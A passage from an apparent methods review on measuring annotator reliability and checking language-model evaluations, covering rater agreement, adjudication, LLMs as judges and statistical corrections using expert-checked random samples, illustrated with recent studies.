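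If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. Reaching 0.8 would take six raters.

Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, reported both figures, which few studies do. Three clinical experts, each with more than 15 years of experience, scored advice that ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 had written for women who had recently given birth, without knowing which model had written it. They had discussed the scoring criteria beforehand using sample answers. The table gives the intraclass correlation for some of their scores.

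| What the experts scored | One expert | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers to standard questions | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Clinical management in answers to standard questions | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Readability of answers to women's own questions | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Completeness of answers to women's own questions | 0.83 | 0.93 |

All four rows match the Spearman–Brown formula. They also show how much more reliable a paper can make its raters look by reporting only the second column. A study that plans to use one annotator, and cites another team's reliability to justify it, needs the figure in the first column. If the other team published only the reliability for an average of three raters, the study can use the formula in reverse to recover the single-rater figure, which converts 0.67 to 0.4.

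The low figures could have arisen even if the experts were careful. Nearly all the answers to the standard questions got high scores, so there was little real difference for the experts to detect. Small differences of opinion then make up most of the variation, much as a few disputed notes dominate kappa when reactions are rare. Zhao and colleagues offer this explanation themselves.

Pooling answers from different models can also raise the reliability figure. The researchers calculated a reliability of 0.83 from both models' answers together. On the women's own questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.68 for completeness, while every DeepSeek answer had a final score of 3. Much of the 0.83 may therefore reflect agreement about which model was better, and the experts might agree far less about which of ChatGPT's answers were the most complete.

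DeepSeek scored higher for safety on the standard questions, 4.48 against 4.24, a statistically significant difference. But the test didn't account for the possibility that a different panel would have scored the answers differently. Zhao and colleagues call findings like this one exploratory. Even 0.41 is only a rough guide to how reliable the safety scores were, because each final score was the median of the three experts' scores, not the average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take 14 experts like these to reach 0.75, the threshold for "good" reliability on the scale Zhao and colleagues used.

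Low single-rater reliability also limits how good a model can look. Suppose each rater's score is the answer's real quality plus personal error. A model that matched the real quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with one rater whose reliability is 0.4, and about 0.82 with the average of three such raters. Its correlation with each rater would still be higher than the 0.4 correlation between raters. This is one reason not to treat agreement between people as a ceiling on what a model can achieve, and James cites other work that argues against doing so.

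Like most methods for estimating error rates, the formula assumes the raters' errors are independent, so it can't help with a knowledge gap they all share.

### Can a model take an annotator's place?

Agreement statistics can also help decide whether a model could replace one of the annotators. Two recent tests compare the model's results with what a person in the same position would achieve, so no one has to judge whether a kappa of, say, 0.6 is high enough.

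Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test needs at least three annotators, who usually label the same 50 to 100 items. Researchers set one annotator aside and calculate the share of items on which the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Because the model is much cheaper, the researchers subtract an allowance from the person's score before comparing the two. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researchers repeat this for every annotator, and the model passes if it does significantly better than the reduced score for at least half of them.

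Suppose three pharmacists label 100 notes, and we compare the model with the third pharmacist on how closely each matches the other two. They do equally well on 80 notes, the model is closer on 8, and the pharmacist is closer on 12. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.88 and the pharmacist 0.92. The allowance is subtracted from the pharmacist's score. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.72, which it does comfortably. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.82, and its lead of 0.06 is too small to rule out chance.

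The test's result therefore depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets. With allowances below 0.05, the four models in this comparison failed on every dataset but one, and with allowances above 0.3 they passed on almost all of them. At the recommended settings, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, though sometimes only when given examples. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might well do better. On images of skin lesions, models passed on judging colour but did poorly on shape, so a pass on one label shouldn't be taken as a pass on the others.

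Like AC1, the test can be too generous when one label dominates. In one dataset of summaries, the annotators' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, and suggest giving the rarer labels more weight.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model agrees with a group of people about as well as the people agree with each other. They calculate alpha for the group, then recalculate it with the model replacing each person in turn. The model passes if the average of these new values is within a small margin of the original alpha. The margin comes from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items, so the test needs at least four annotators. A separate sample-size calculation sets the minimum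 of 80 items.

GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with and without the model. It failed on judgements of whether political statements were true, although alpha hardly changed there either, from 0.098 to 0.100.

He et al. conclude that the model is a better substitute on matters of taste than on matters that require knowledge. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. People agreed so little about the statements that replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090. The margin was also unstable, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repeated runs, so the result could easily be due to noise. Swapping one person also has less effect in a larger group, and 43 people judged the statements.

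Neither test shows that the labels are right. If three students all miss the potassium note, a model that also misses it will match their labels better than one that finds it. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, and they offer a version for studies with only one expert. The expert and a few non-experts label the same subset of items, and the researchers check whether the model's labels or the non-experts' are closer to the expert's. This still requires several people and assumes the expert's labels are correct.

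Both tests need a panel because they measure the model against the ordinary disagreement between people. With one annotator, that disagreement can't be measured, so the student's kappa of 0.59 with the model has no baseline. If a second student agreed with the first at a kappa of only 0.50, the model would look like a good substitute, but at 0.85 it would not.

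## What do a second annotator and an expert adjudicator add?

In double annotation, two people independently label the same items, such as two students labeling the same discharge notes. Somebody then settles their disagreements to fix one reference label per item, which is called adjudication. How much the labels improve depends on who adjudicates and which notes that person sees.

### The steps

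Most teams begin with a pilot, in which two annotators label a small batch, say 30 notes, then compare answers and use their disagreements to repair the codebook. The penicillin note would probably come up here, and the team would have to write a rule for it. Because the annotators have discussed those 30 notes, the notes shouldn't count towards the agreement figure.

Both annotators then label the main sample blind, without consulting each other. They also need to see the same material. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) asked people whether a model's output contained an attempt to run a particular software tool. The first annotator saw long outputs cut off at 2,400 characters, while the second saw them in full. Kappa between the two was 0.74 over 97 outputs, but 0.97 on the 62 that both had seen in identical form. Part of this difference may be because shorter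 outputs are easier to judge, but the first annotator could not have labelled at least one output correctly, because the attempt came after the cut.

The second annotator can label all or part of the sample. Labeling part of it measures reliability but doesn't correct the remaining labels. If the second student labels 50 of the 200 notes and disagrees with the first on 5, the two would probably have disagreed on about 15 of the other 150, but nobody knows which 15. The estimate is also rough, since 90% agreement on 50 notes has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

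The researchers calculate agreement before the annotators talk. Afterwards the annotators will agree on nearly everything, so a kappa calculated then is little use for judging the codebook. Keeping both sets of original labels helps readers see what adjudication changed.

### What a second reader catches

Gartlehner and colleagues measured the benefit of a second reader in a 2020 randomised trial of abstract screening. In this task, reviewers read short summaries of studies and decide which might belong in a systematic review (a survey of all the evidence on a question). They randomly assigned 280 people on an online platform to batches of abstracts on a drug topic or a public health topic. The participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers checked the decisions against two published reviews.

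Single reviewers missed about 13% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed about 2.5%. But pairs correctly excluded only 69% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 79% for single reviewers, as expected when one person's yes is enough to keep an abstract in. If the reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, pairs would have missed about 2% of the relevant studies and correctly excluded about 63% of the irrelevant ones. So the reviewers shared some of their mistakes, but not most.

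Under the same rule, a note would count as reporting a drug reaction if either of two students said yes. The study would find more of the reactions but raise more false alarms. That suits a search for rare harms, where somebody will read every hit anyway, but not reference labels, because the model would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with a false alarm.

In specialised datasets, the second annotator usually covers only part of the material. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) presents 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. One annotator with specialist experience wrote every question and reference answer. A second person then answered 180 of the questions from the passages supplied, without seeing the reference answers, and the two agreed on 86.1%. Kappa, which applies only to the yes-or-no questions about whether two passages contradict each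 other, was 0.712 on 35 questions.

Eight of the 25 disagreements were not real. Pall compared the answers with a text-matching program, which marked these eight calculations as different. When Pall read them, each pair had reached the same result and differed only in such things as currency symbols or how much working they showed. Counting these pairs as matches raises overall agreement to about 91%. The remaining 17 are more informative, since any of them could mean that the reference answer is wrong or that the passage supports two answers.

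Each question was supposed to have one answer that a reader could work out from the passage alone, and the second annotator tested whether it did. In a separate check, a non-specialist answered 80% of 60 medium and hard questions correctly, which suggests that the passages supply much of the necessary knowledge. The discharge notes are different because a second student who reads the whole potassium note still lacks the pharmacology.

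In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), four specialists labelled ChatGPT's answers to 14,132 questions from people in Nepal. Only one specialist labelled each conversation, but they could consult one another when unsure. Two of them also independently labelled the answers to 100 questions as accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, with a kappa of 0.764. Kappa was 0.873 on 500 answers that the experts could label only as accurate or inaccurate. It was probably higher in part because there was no middle category, where two people can most easily differ.

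The double annotation covered only accuracy, and it is doubtful that it represents the other labels too, as the researchers assumed. Their main result was that only 35.1% of answers were "proper", although 62.1% were accurate. The difference comes from the other labels, above all completeness, since 74% of answers were incomplete. Two experts can usually agree that a stated fact is wrong, but whether an answer leaves out something essential is more a matter of opinion. The study has no evidence that a second expert would have made the same judgments about completeness.

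### Three ways to settle a disagreement

When annotators disagree, a team can take a majority vote, have the annotators discuss the item until they agree, or ask an outside specialist. Suppose two students label the 200 discharge notes blind. On 170 ordinary notes, each student independently makes careless slips 5% of the time. The other 30 notes contain a reaction that takes pharmacology knowledge to recognise. Both students miss it in 24 of these notes, and one of the two happens to recognise it in the other 6.

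Each of the two students is right on about 82% of the notes. They agree on 89% of the notes and disagree on the other 11%, or about 22 notes. If a pharmacist reads those 22 and gets them all right, the labels are right on about 88% of all the notes. Nearly all the remaining errors are on notes where the students agreed, which the pharmacist never saw. If a third student casts the deciding vote instead, and also misses everything that requires pharmacology knowledge, the labels are right on about 84%. The vote removes nearly all the careless mistakes, but it also overrules a student who recognised a reaction that the other two missed.

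| | Majority vote of three | Discussion | Outside specialist reads the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's careless slip | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| A vague rule in the codebook | Hides it behind a 2–1 count | Exposes it, so the team can rewrite the rule | Settles it by the specialist's own reading |
| Something only one annotator knows | Outvotes that annotator | Can spread it, if the others accept the argument | Recognises it |
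| A gap that all the annotators share | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it, because nobody disagreed |

Discussion works better than majority voting when one person has noticed something that others can then see for themselves. In 2018, Krause and colleagues at Google found evidence of this in retinal photographs graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. They compared reference grades set by a majority vote of several ophthalmologists with grades that retina specialists discussed until they agreed.

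Judged against the retinal specialists' consensus, the ophthalmologists' majority vote found only 84% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, though it correctly cleared 98% of the other images. The researchers reviewed 193 images on which the two methods differed. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved flaws in the image, and 16% involved bleeding that the ophthalmologists had misclassified. A microaneurysm is easy to overlook but easy to see once a colleague points it out, so discussion could well catch one that a vote would miss.

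The comparison mixes the effects of discussion and specialisation, because the doctors who discussed were also the more specialised ones. Discussion may have mattered, because the two groups overlapped in how well their individual grades agreed with the consensus. Single retinal specialists had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 and single ophthalmologists 0.80 to 0.84, even though the retinal specialists' own opinions had helped to form the consensus.

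The choice of reference also affected how well an algorithm scored. Krause and colleagues' program found 97% of moderate or worse cases and ruled out 92% of the rest when scored against the consensus. Scoring it against the ophthalmologists' vote would have penalized it for finding cases the vote had missed.

Discussion also produces agreement whether or not the group is right. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this with groups of three language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*. The models labelled texts from finance, law and biomedicine, read one another's labels and reasons, and labelled again, for up to two rounds. Agreement became nearly perfect on all five datasets. Accuracy against specialists' labels rose too, but the researchers treated an item as unrecoverable if none of the three models had started with the right label. One model, Claude 3.7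 Sonnet, rarely changed its label, right or wrong. The other two changed theirs more readily, including some that had been right. People discussing labels probably do something similar, with the most senior person rarely changing their label.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

If a student disagrees with the model on 32 of 200 notes and rechecks only those 32, the agreement rate can rise but not fall. Each label the student changes will then match the model's, and the 168 notes on which they already agreed stay as they are. Even if the student relabeled the 32 notes by tossing a coin, agreement would rise from 84% to about 92%.

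Wang and Sang wrote a program to detect attempts to use a tool and measured its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. The first annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the program's verdicts and confirmed 28 of its 40 clearest positives. The researchers then showed the annotator the 13 outputs on which the two disagreed. The annotator changed ten labels, all towards the program's verdict, which raised precision from 0.70 to 0.95 and kappa from 0.71 to 0.94. Wang and Sang noticed that this review was a mistake and published the figures from before and after it.

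Many of those changes were probably right. In most of the disputed outputs, the attempt came after a block of code, and the annotator had read the code and stopped. But nobody had looked for outputs on which the annotator and the program were both wrong.

Wang and Sang therefore had a second annotator label the same outputs from scratch, which gave a precision of 0.975. They then sent the 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the program did not all agree to a third person, who saw none of the earlier labels. This adjudicator disagreed with the program on 6 of the 15, and precision fell to 0.900. The first re-check, the second annotator and the adjudicator gave precisions corresponding to 38, 39 and 36 of 40 outputs, so the program looks about as good under each. The direction of the change matters more, because the best procedure gave the lowest score. Wang and Sang would have reported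 a higher precision if they had stopped after the first re-check or the second annotator.

Even the last procedure could miss attempts. The researchers had stored only the first 4,000 characters of each output, and 10 of the 98 outputs reached that limit. If an attempt came after the cutoff, the program and the annotators would all agree that there was none, so the output would never reach the adjudicator.

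### A specialist with a stake in the result

An outside specialist needs to be independent of the system, the test, and any company with a commercial interest in the technology. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a system that helps language models answer questions about patients' records. The system tracks whether a note says that the patient has a condition, doesn't have it, used to have it, or has a relative with it. Stinard, an emergency physician, built the system, wrote the test of 400 questions about 43 patients, and founded a company that is exploring commercial uses of the technology.

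Stinard first audited 120 questions alone. Each had two unlabeled answers in random order, one from Claude Opus 4.6 by itself and one from Claude with the system's help. Stinard marked 27.5% of the unaided answers and 62.5% of the aided ones correct. In a statistical test, the probability of a 35-point gap arising by chance was less than one in a hundred million.

Stinard and two physicians from outside the project, one senior and one a resident (a doctor still in specialist training), then rated the answers to 50 questions, again without knowing which came from the system. The table shows the share of answers that counted as correct, depending on whose ratings are used. The last row follows from the paper's other figures.

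| Who had to mark the answer correct | Claude alone | Claude with the system | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 |
| The senior outside physician | 24% | 54% | 30 |
| The resident | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| At least two of the three | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| Both outside physicians | 24% | 46% | 22 |
| Either outside physician | 64% | 74% | 10 |

The paper's three main physician figures are therefore gains of 35 points from the author alone, 24 from the majority of three, and 22 from the two outsiders. The first comes from 120 questions and the other two from 50, so the fall from 35 to 24 doesn't by itself measure the effect of adding raters. On the same 50 questions, the table shows a gain of 36 points from Stinard's ratings alone, so adding two colleagues reduced the gain by a third.

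This doesn't prove that Stinard's judgement was biased, since the senior outside physician found nearly as large a gain. The resident, the least experienced of the three, was more generous, marking 65 of the 100 answers correct, against 46 for Stinard and 39 for the senior physician. The resident seems to have accepted answers that the other two called partially correct, mostly from Claude alone, which shrinks the difference.

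However, Stinard describes the resident as the only rater with no previous relationship to the author, so experience and independence favour different raters, and three raters are too few to separate the two effects. The two outsiders also agreed with each other less (a kappa of 0.36) than either did with Stinard (0.43 to 0.49). The blinding may also have been imperfect, especially for the person who designed the system, because the system's answers often have a recognisable form, opening with a phrase like "Current state:", while Claude alone often replied that it had insufficient information.

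Without the author's ratings, there is still a gain however the two outsiders' ratings are combined, but its size varies a great deal. The gain is 22 points if both must accept an answer, 10 if either's acceptance is enough, and 16 if their separate gains are averaged. Stinard made the 22 the main result only after a reviewer objected to the author's part in the ratings, and acknowledges making this choice after the data were collected. With only 50 questions, the plausible range for the 22-point gain is 5 to 32 points.

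If the paper had reported only the first audit, readers would have seen one specialist's review of blinded answers to 120 questions, with a very small p-value. By the usual standards, that is much better than having a student record judgments in a spreadsheet. But readers could not have known that another doctor might put the gain at 2 points.

The outside physicians were most useful for checking the reference answers, which software had generated. Stinard judged 56% of the references defective, and the two outside physicians judged 61% and 64% defective. The software often read "history of heart failure" as meaning that the heart failure was over, when doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition. All three physicians agreed with one another more about the references than about the model's answers. Stinard's verdict counted against Stinard's own test and the outside physicians confirmed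 it, so it is much easier to believe than the 35 points.

### Can a language model be the second annotator?

A researcher with one student and no budget might use a language model as the second annotator, which could label all 200 notes in minutes.

Early results for LLM judges in specialised fields were discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two model-written answers to requests in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. The specialists often rejected answers because the advice was outdated or harmful, which GPT-4 tended to overlook.

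GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both fields. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 points and lowered its agreement with the lay people by 4 points, which narrowed the gap only a little.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found the same tendency on a larger scale. They had 11 models judge the same items that people had judged in 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria, though they call this speculative. They also warn that people and models can agree because they have similar biases.

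These figures describe old models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that the typical published evaluation tests models well behind the best available at the time, so the literature is a poor guide to current judges. Even the 2025 study by Tseng and colleagues, in which four standard models matched specialists' labels on 64% to 69% of items, used models from 2024 and early 2025. Agreement also varied widely by dataset. All four models matched the specialists on more than 80% of the items in a dataset of contract clauses, but on less than half of those in another legal dataset.

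Some newer results are better. In the empathy study described earlier, language models came closer to the experts than crowd workers did. The newest models also did better than the doctoral students on the reports of violence in Pakistan. The AI judge that rated sources with experts' guidance agreed well with the experts.

Stinard's test of a recent model as a judge was less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physician on 17 of 30 answers, was too strict on 11, and was too lenient on 2. But the judge was given the reference answers, and more than half of those in the larger audit were defective. Much of its strictness may come from following the researchers' instructions and marking correct answers wrong because the references were wrong. The sample of 30 answers is too small to say more.

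A high agreement score can still mislead if the second annotator is too closely tied to the model under test. Pall had Llama 3.3 70B answer 150 of the regulatory questions to check the specialist's answers, and reports 90.7% agreement, although the figures for the four question types average about 86%. Llama 3.3 was also one of the twelve models that Pall later ranked on the benchmark. Pall removed questions on which the check showed a genuine disagreement, and any that Llama had simply got wrong would otherwise have counted against it in the ranking. The effect must be small, because only about 1.3% of the questions were removed, but it would be larger in a study that relied more heavily on the model's check. Stinard's judge had a closer tie, because it was the same model that had written the answers.

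The safest use of a model is to flag notes for a person to review. The student described earlier wrongly accepted 16 of the model's 40 wrong answers and rightly accepted 152 of its 160 correct ones. Suppose a different model judges all 200 answers, accepting 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the rates Choi and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 on an exam with images. If its mistakes are independent of the student's, it will reject about 10 of the 16 wrong answers the student accepted, along with about 24 of the correct ones. A pharmacist could read those 34 notes in an afternoon and correct about 10 labels.

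If the judge accepts the same 16 wrong answers as the student, the pharmacist will read about 24 notes and find nothing to correct. The student's labels would stay unchanged, and the researchers could easily take that as a good sign.

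## How can a study make the most of little expert time?

A pharmacist could read a random sample of all the notes, including the ones that look easy, instead of only those that another model flags. This won't find every mistake, but it lets the researchers estimate how far off the student's overall figure is.

### Correcting the student's figure

Suppose the study has grown to 1,000 model answers, of which the student accepts 840. The researchers pick 100 of the notes at random, and a pharmacist judges the model's answers on them without seeing the student's ticks. The pharmacist rejects 8 answers that the student accepted and accepts 2 that the student rejected. The student's acceptance rate on these notes is therefore 6 points too high, so the researchers subtract 6 points from the student's overall rate of 84% and report 78%.

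> corrected accuracy = student's acceptance rate on all notes + average of (pharmacist's verdict − student's verdict) on the random notes

A verdict is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 8 from the pharmacist's 100 labels alone. The student's labels help because they matched the pharmacist's on 90 of the 100 notes, so the correction varies less from note to note than the model's correctness does. Without the student, the pharmacist would have to read about 180 notes to get the same margin.

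Using a less accurate student's verdicts can make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. If the pharmacist had overturned 13 acceptances and 7 rejections, the correction would still be 6 points, but the margin would be almost 9. Researchers can avoid this by giving the student's verdicts less weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of about 0.4 reduces the margin to 7.6 points, slightly less than it would be without the student.

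The earlier formula, which estimates accuracy from an annotator's true and false acceptance rates, is less precise with the same labels. If the student accepted 84 of the 100 notes, including 76 of the 78 answers the pharmacist calls right and 8 of the 22 the pharmacist calls wrong, the formula would also give an accuracy of 78%. But the margin would be at least 8.5 points, because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates.

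Choi and colleagues found a similar problem when language models judged one another's exam answers. They tested whether measuring a judge's error rates and correcting for them takes fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. Even under ideal conditions, it did in only 6 of 56 model pairings on a text exam, and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet correcting for its errors would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct checking.

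### Known chances of selection

Statisticians have several versions of the subtraction method. Egami and Shin name prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning as widely used ones. These methods were designed to correct AI predictions, but they work the same way with a student's labels. They assume nothing about the errors in those labels. The student could miss every potassium reaction, or make exactly the model's mistakes, and the corrected figure would still be right on average.

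In return, the researchers must control which notes the specialist reads and give every note a known, nonzero chance of selection. A simple random sample works. So does a sample in which notes from one ward have twice the usual chance, as long as each of those notes then counts half as much. The first 100 notes in the spreadsheet don't work, and neither do the 100 notes the student found hardest.

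The methods can also correct comparisons between groups, which even very accurate labels can distort. Suppose 30% of 500 older patients and 20% of 500 younger ones had a drug reaction. An annotator finds every reaction among the younger patients but misses a third of those among the older ones, perhaps because they involve blood tests. The labels are 95% accurate, yet they show a rate of 20% in both groups. A large enough random subset labelled by a specialist would reveal the difference.

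### Ten cardiology notes

The French heart failure study *Is Clinical Text Enough?* used a small version of this design. The team wanted to mark 23 kinds of passage in clinical notes, such as illnesses and treatments. The non-expert and the cardiology expert described earlier both corrected the marks of a rule-based program. The non-expert also annotated the expert's 10 notes independently so the team could compare their annotations. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the agreement figure but doesn't give the figure.

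Even perfect agreement on ten notes would have been weak evidence of the annotator's accuracy, because an annotator who gets a quarter of all notes wrong will still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. If a specialist overturned one of ten verdicts in the student's study, the corrected accuracy would have a margin of error of about 19 points.

Each note contains many passages, so the French team could compare far more than ten labels. But passages in the same note tend to be similarly easy or hard, and some kinds of passage are rare. When the team scored a trained model against the expert's 10 notes, its F1 ranged from 0.44 to 1.00 across the 23 kinds. A score of 0.44 could mean that the expert marked six passages and the model found two of them.

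The team also used the expert's corrections to improve the rule-based program. This was probably the better use of ten notes, because a single note can reveal a bad rule.

### A correction on 121,070 texts

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) applied the method on a much larger scale to estimate how much US foundations and charities gave universities for research. Donors describe each grant on a tax return in a few words, such as "General support" or "Cancer research". The returns for 2020 to 2024 contain 121,070 distinct descriptions. A rule-based program and three language models labelled them all. Three people independently read a sample of 651, then discussed the 152 they disagreed on and settled on an answer for each.

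Koomullil used the machine labels to build eight sets of predictions, with totals ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction against a sample that people had read, all eight estimates were within $0.4 billion of one another, so the choice of machine labels hardly mattered.

Who supplied the reference labels mattered much more. The estimated total varied by $3.93 billion depending on whose labels were used, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. The first reader's labels gave $11.29 billion, and the three readers' consensus labels gave $13.49 billion. The correction removes the machines' errors relative to the reference, so any mistakes or personal standards in the reference carry through to the result. Likewise, the student's corrected 78% could be several points higher or lower with a different pharmacist.

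### Sending specialists the contested cases

For 90 of the 100 notes in the random sample, the pharmacist only confirmed what the student had written. Researchers can instead send specialists the notes on which several models or annotators disagree, where mistakes are more likely. Nakamura and colleagues found that models mostly disagree on the texts people also disagree on.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this signal to improve a codebook for sorting what mathematics tutors say into 30 categories. Two education experts had written an early version, then spent six months refining it. The researchers had six models apply the early version to 6,595 new remarks and picked out those the models disagreed on most. They then tried three ways for the experts to help a model rewrite the codebook. For each version, they measured how often the six models' combined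 labels matched the experts' labels on another 4,032 remarks.

| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the early codebook | Not reported | 53.4% |
| Edited a model's proposed revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Labelled 60 contested remarks and explained each choice | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
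| Refined the codebook over six months | About 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

Editing a draft was the least useful option, much as checking answers on a screen catches fewer errors than labelling blind. The experts who labelled contested remarks did not see the models' labels or the category that had led the researchers to choose each remark. They could choose any of the 30 categories and used 24, so their reasons also covered a wider range.

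The result doesn't show that three hours of expert time can replace 300. The experts did these tasks after finishing the six months of work, so they knew which distinctions were hard. They also did the tasks in the order the table lists them, with labelling last. The project had only two experts and one codebook. But a pharmacist who already knows the field could probably improve the student's one-sentence codebook more by labelling 60 contested notes and giving reasons than by editing a draft.

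### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, produced final labels by having people review only points of disagreement. The task was to turn French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 into a table of doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two models transcribed each page. The system accepted every field on which they agreed, and a person settled the rest. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a final reviewer looked only at fields where the two results differed.

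On a test page of 380 fields, the individual models had word error rates of 4.4% to 14.1%. The two pairs of models, each with a human checker, reached 3.0% and 0.8%, and the full procedure reached 0.3%. The final reviewer had to correct only 16 fields. That reviewer was also one of the two human checkers, which Yi says should make the result worse than using three separate people would.

Two mistakes remained. In one, a line-break hyphen led three of the four models to read "Taibout" as "Taitbout". The first pair of models agreed on the wrong spelling, so the system accepted it. The second pair disagreed, but the person chose the same wrong spelling. The two results therefore matched, and the final reviewer never saw the field.

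Yi also checked 60 randomly chosen fields that the system had accepted automatically in the larger dataset, and found no errors. This is the right kind of check, but 60 fields are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 5%. The system automatically accepted more than 11,000 fields for each pair of models, so there could still be over 500 mistakes per pair.

Agreement between models is safer evidence of a correct answer in transcription than in yes-or-no labelling, because two models that misread a name will often spell it differently, while two that get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree. In the grants study, all three language models gave the same wrong answer, judged against the human reference, on 25 of the 651 sampled texts (3.8%). If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 0.2%. At least one model was wrong on 150 texts, so a reviewer who read only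 the texts where the models disagreed would have missed a sixth of those 150.

### Why contested cases alone give the wrong accuracy

Suppose several models disagree on 200 of the student's 1,000 notes. The model under test is right on half of those and on 85% of the other 800, so its true accuracy is 78%. A pharmacist who reads only the contested notes will measure an accuracy of about 50%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias because it comes from the choice of which cases to verify.

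Even if the pharmacist reads every contested note, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, by the bounds that Choi and colleagues set out for partly checked data. The pharmacist would know that the model is right on 100 notes and wrong on 100, but the other 800 could all be right or all be wrong.

The solution is to sample at random from both groups and weight the results by group size. If the pharmacist finds that 50% of the contested answers and 85% of the others are right, the estimate is (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 85%), or 78%. The same approach works for groups based on a model's confidence, even if that confidence is badly exaggerated, because the researchers use it only to form the groups.

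The number of notes read from each group also matters. Choi and colleagues simulated checking 200 of GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by confidence. Sampling equally from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while sampling in proportion to group size gave 2.46. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would give about 2.8. Equal sampling was less accurate than not grouping at all because the smallest groups took up much of the sample.

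More elaborate targeting can reduce error further. Koomullil used the recorded human labels to simulate a reviewer who reads 100 texts. A program learns from the reviewer's first batch where the machine labels are doubtful, then gives texts with more money at stake and more doubtful labels a higher chance of selection. This reduced the typical error in the total by 42% compared with choosing texts according to money alone. The reduction was 9% to 36% with other human references, and it almost vanished under one setting of the program.

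Very low chances of selection can distort an estimate, because a text with a one in 5,000 chance represents 5,000 texts if it is selected. In the grants study, two such texts raised one estimate from 4.3% to 16.8%. When Koomullil let chances of selection fall close to zero, the intervals were also too narrow. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum chance of selection for every text.

The pharmacist in the smaller study could split the 100 notes, using 70 chosen at random to measure accuracy and 30 contested ones to help repair the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading the random notes first, to see how often the codebook gives a clear answer. If the team then changes a rule, it needs a fresh random sample, because the old one measured accuracy under the old rule.

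### Can a study do without trusted labels?

Egami and Shin's method, described earlier, uses three or more imperfect raters to estimate how often each one says yes when the truth is yes, and how often when it is no. It then rescales each rater's labels:

> rescaled label = (label − false-yes rate) ÷ (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

If a rater says yes to 90% of notes with a real reaction and 10% of notes without one, each yes can be scored as 1.125 and each no as −0.125. Over many notes, these scores average 1 when there was a reaction and 0 when there wasn't. The rescaled labels can therefore replace the true labels in an average or a regression.

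The estimated rates will be slightly wrong, so the method multiplies rescaled labels from different raters to reduce the resulting error. With three raters, it takes three times the average product of two labels and subtracts twice the product of all three. Suppose mistakes in the rates make every rater's rescaled labels average 0.95 instead of 1 on notes with a reaction. The combined figure is 3 × 0.95² − 2 × 0.95³, or about 0.993, so the error shrinks from 5% to less than 1%.

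This protects against poor estimates of the rates, but not against raters who share a blind spot that the measured features don't capture. Koomullil tried a simpler relative of the method, the Dawid–Skene model, on the four machine readers with no human labels. It gave a total of $14.0 billion, which was inside the interval based on the three readers' settled labels but outside the one based on the first reader's labels. A version that allowed the machines' errors to be related gave $15.0 billion, which was too high by both sets of labels.

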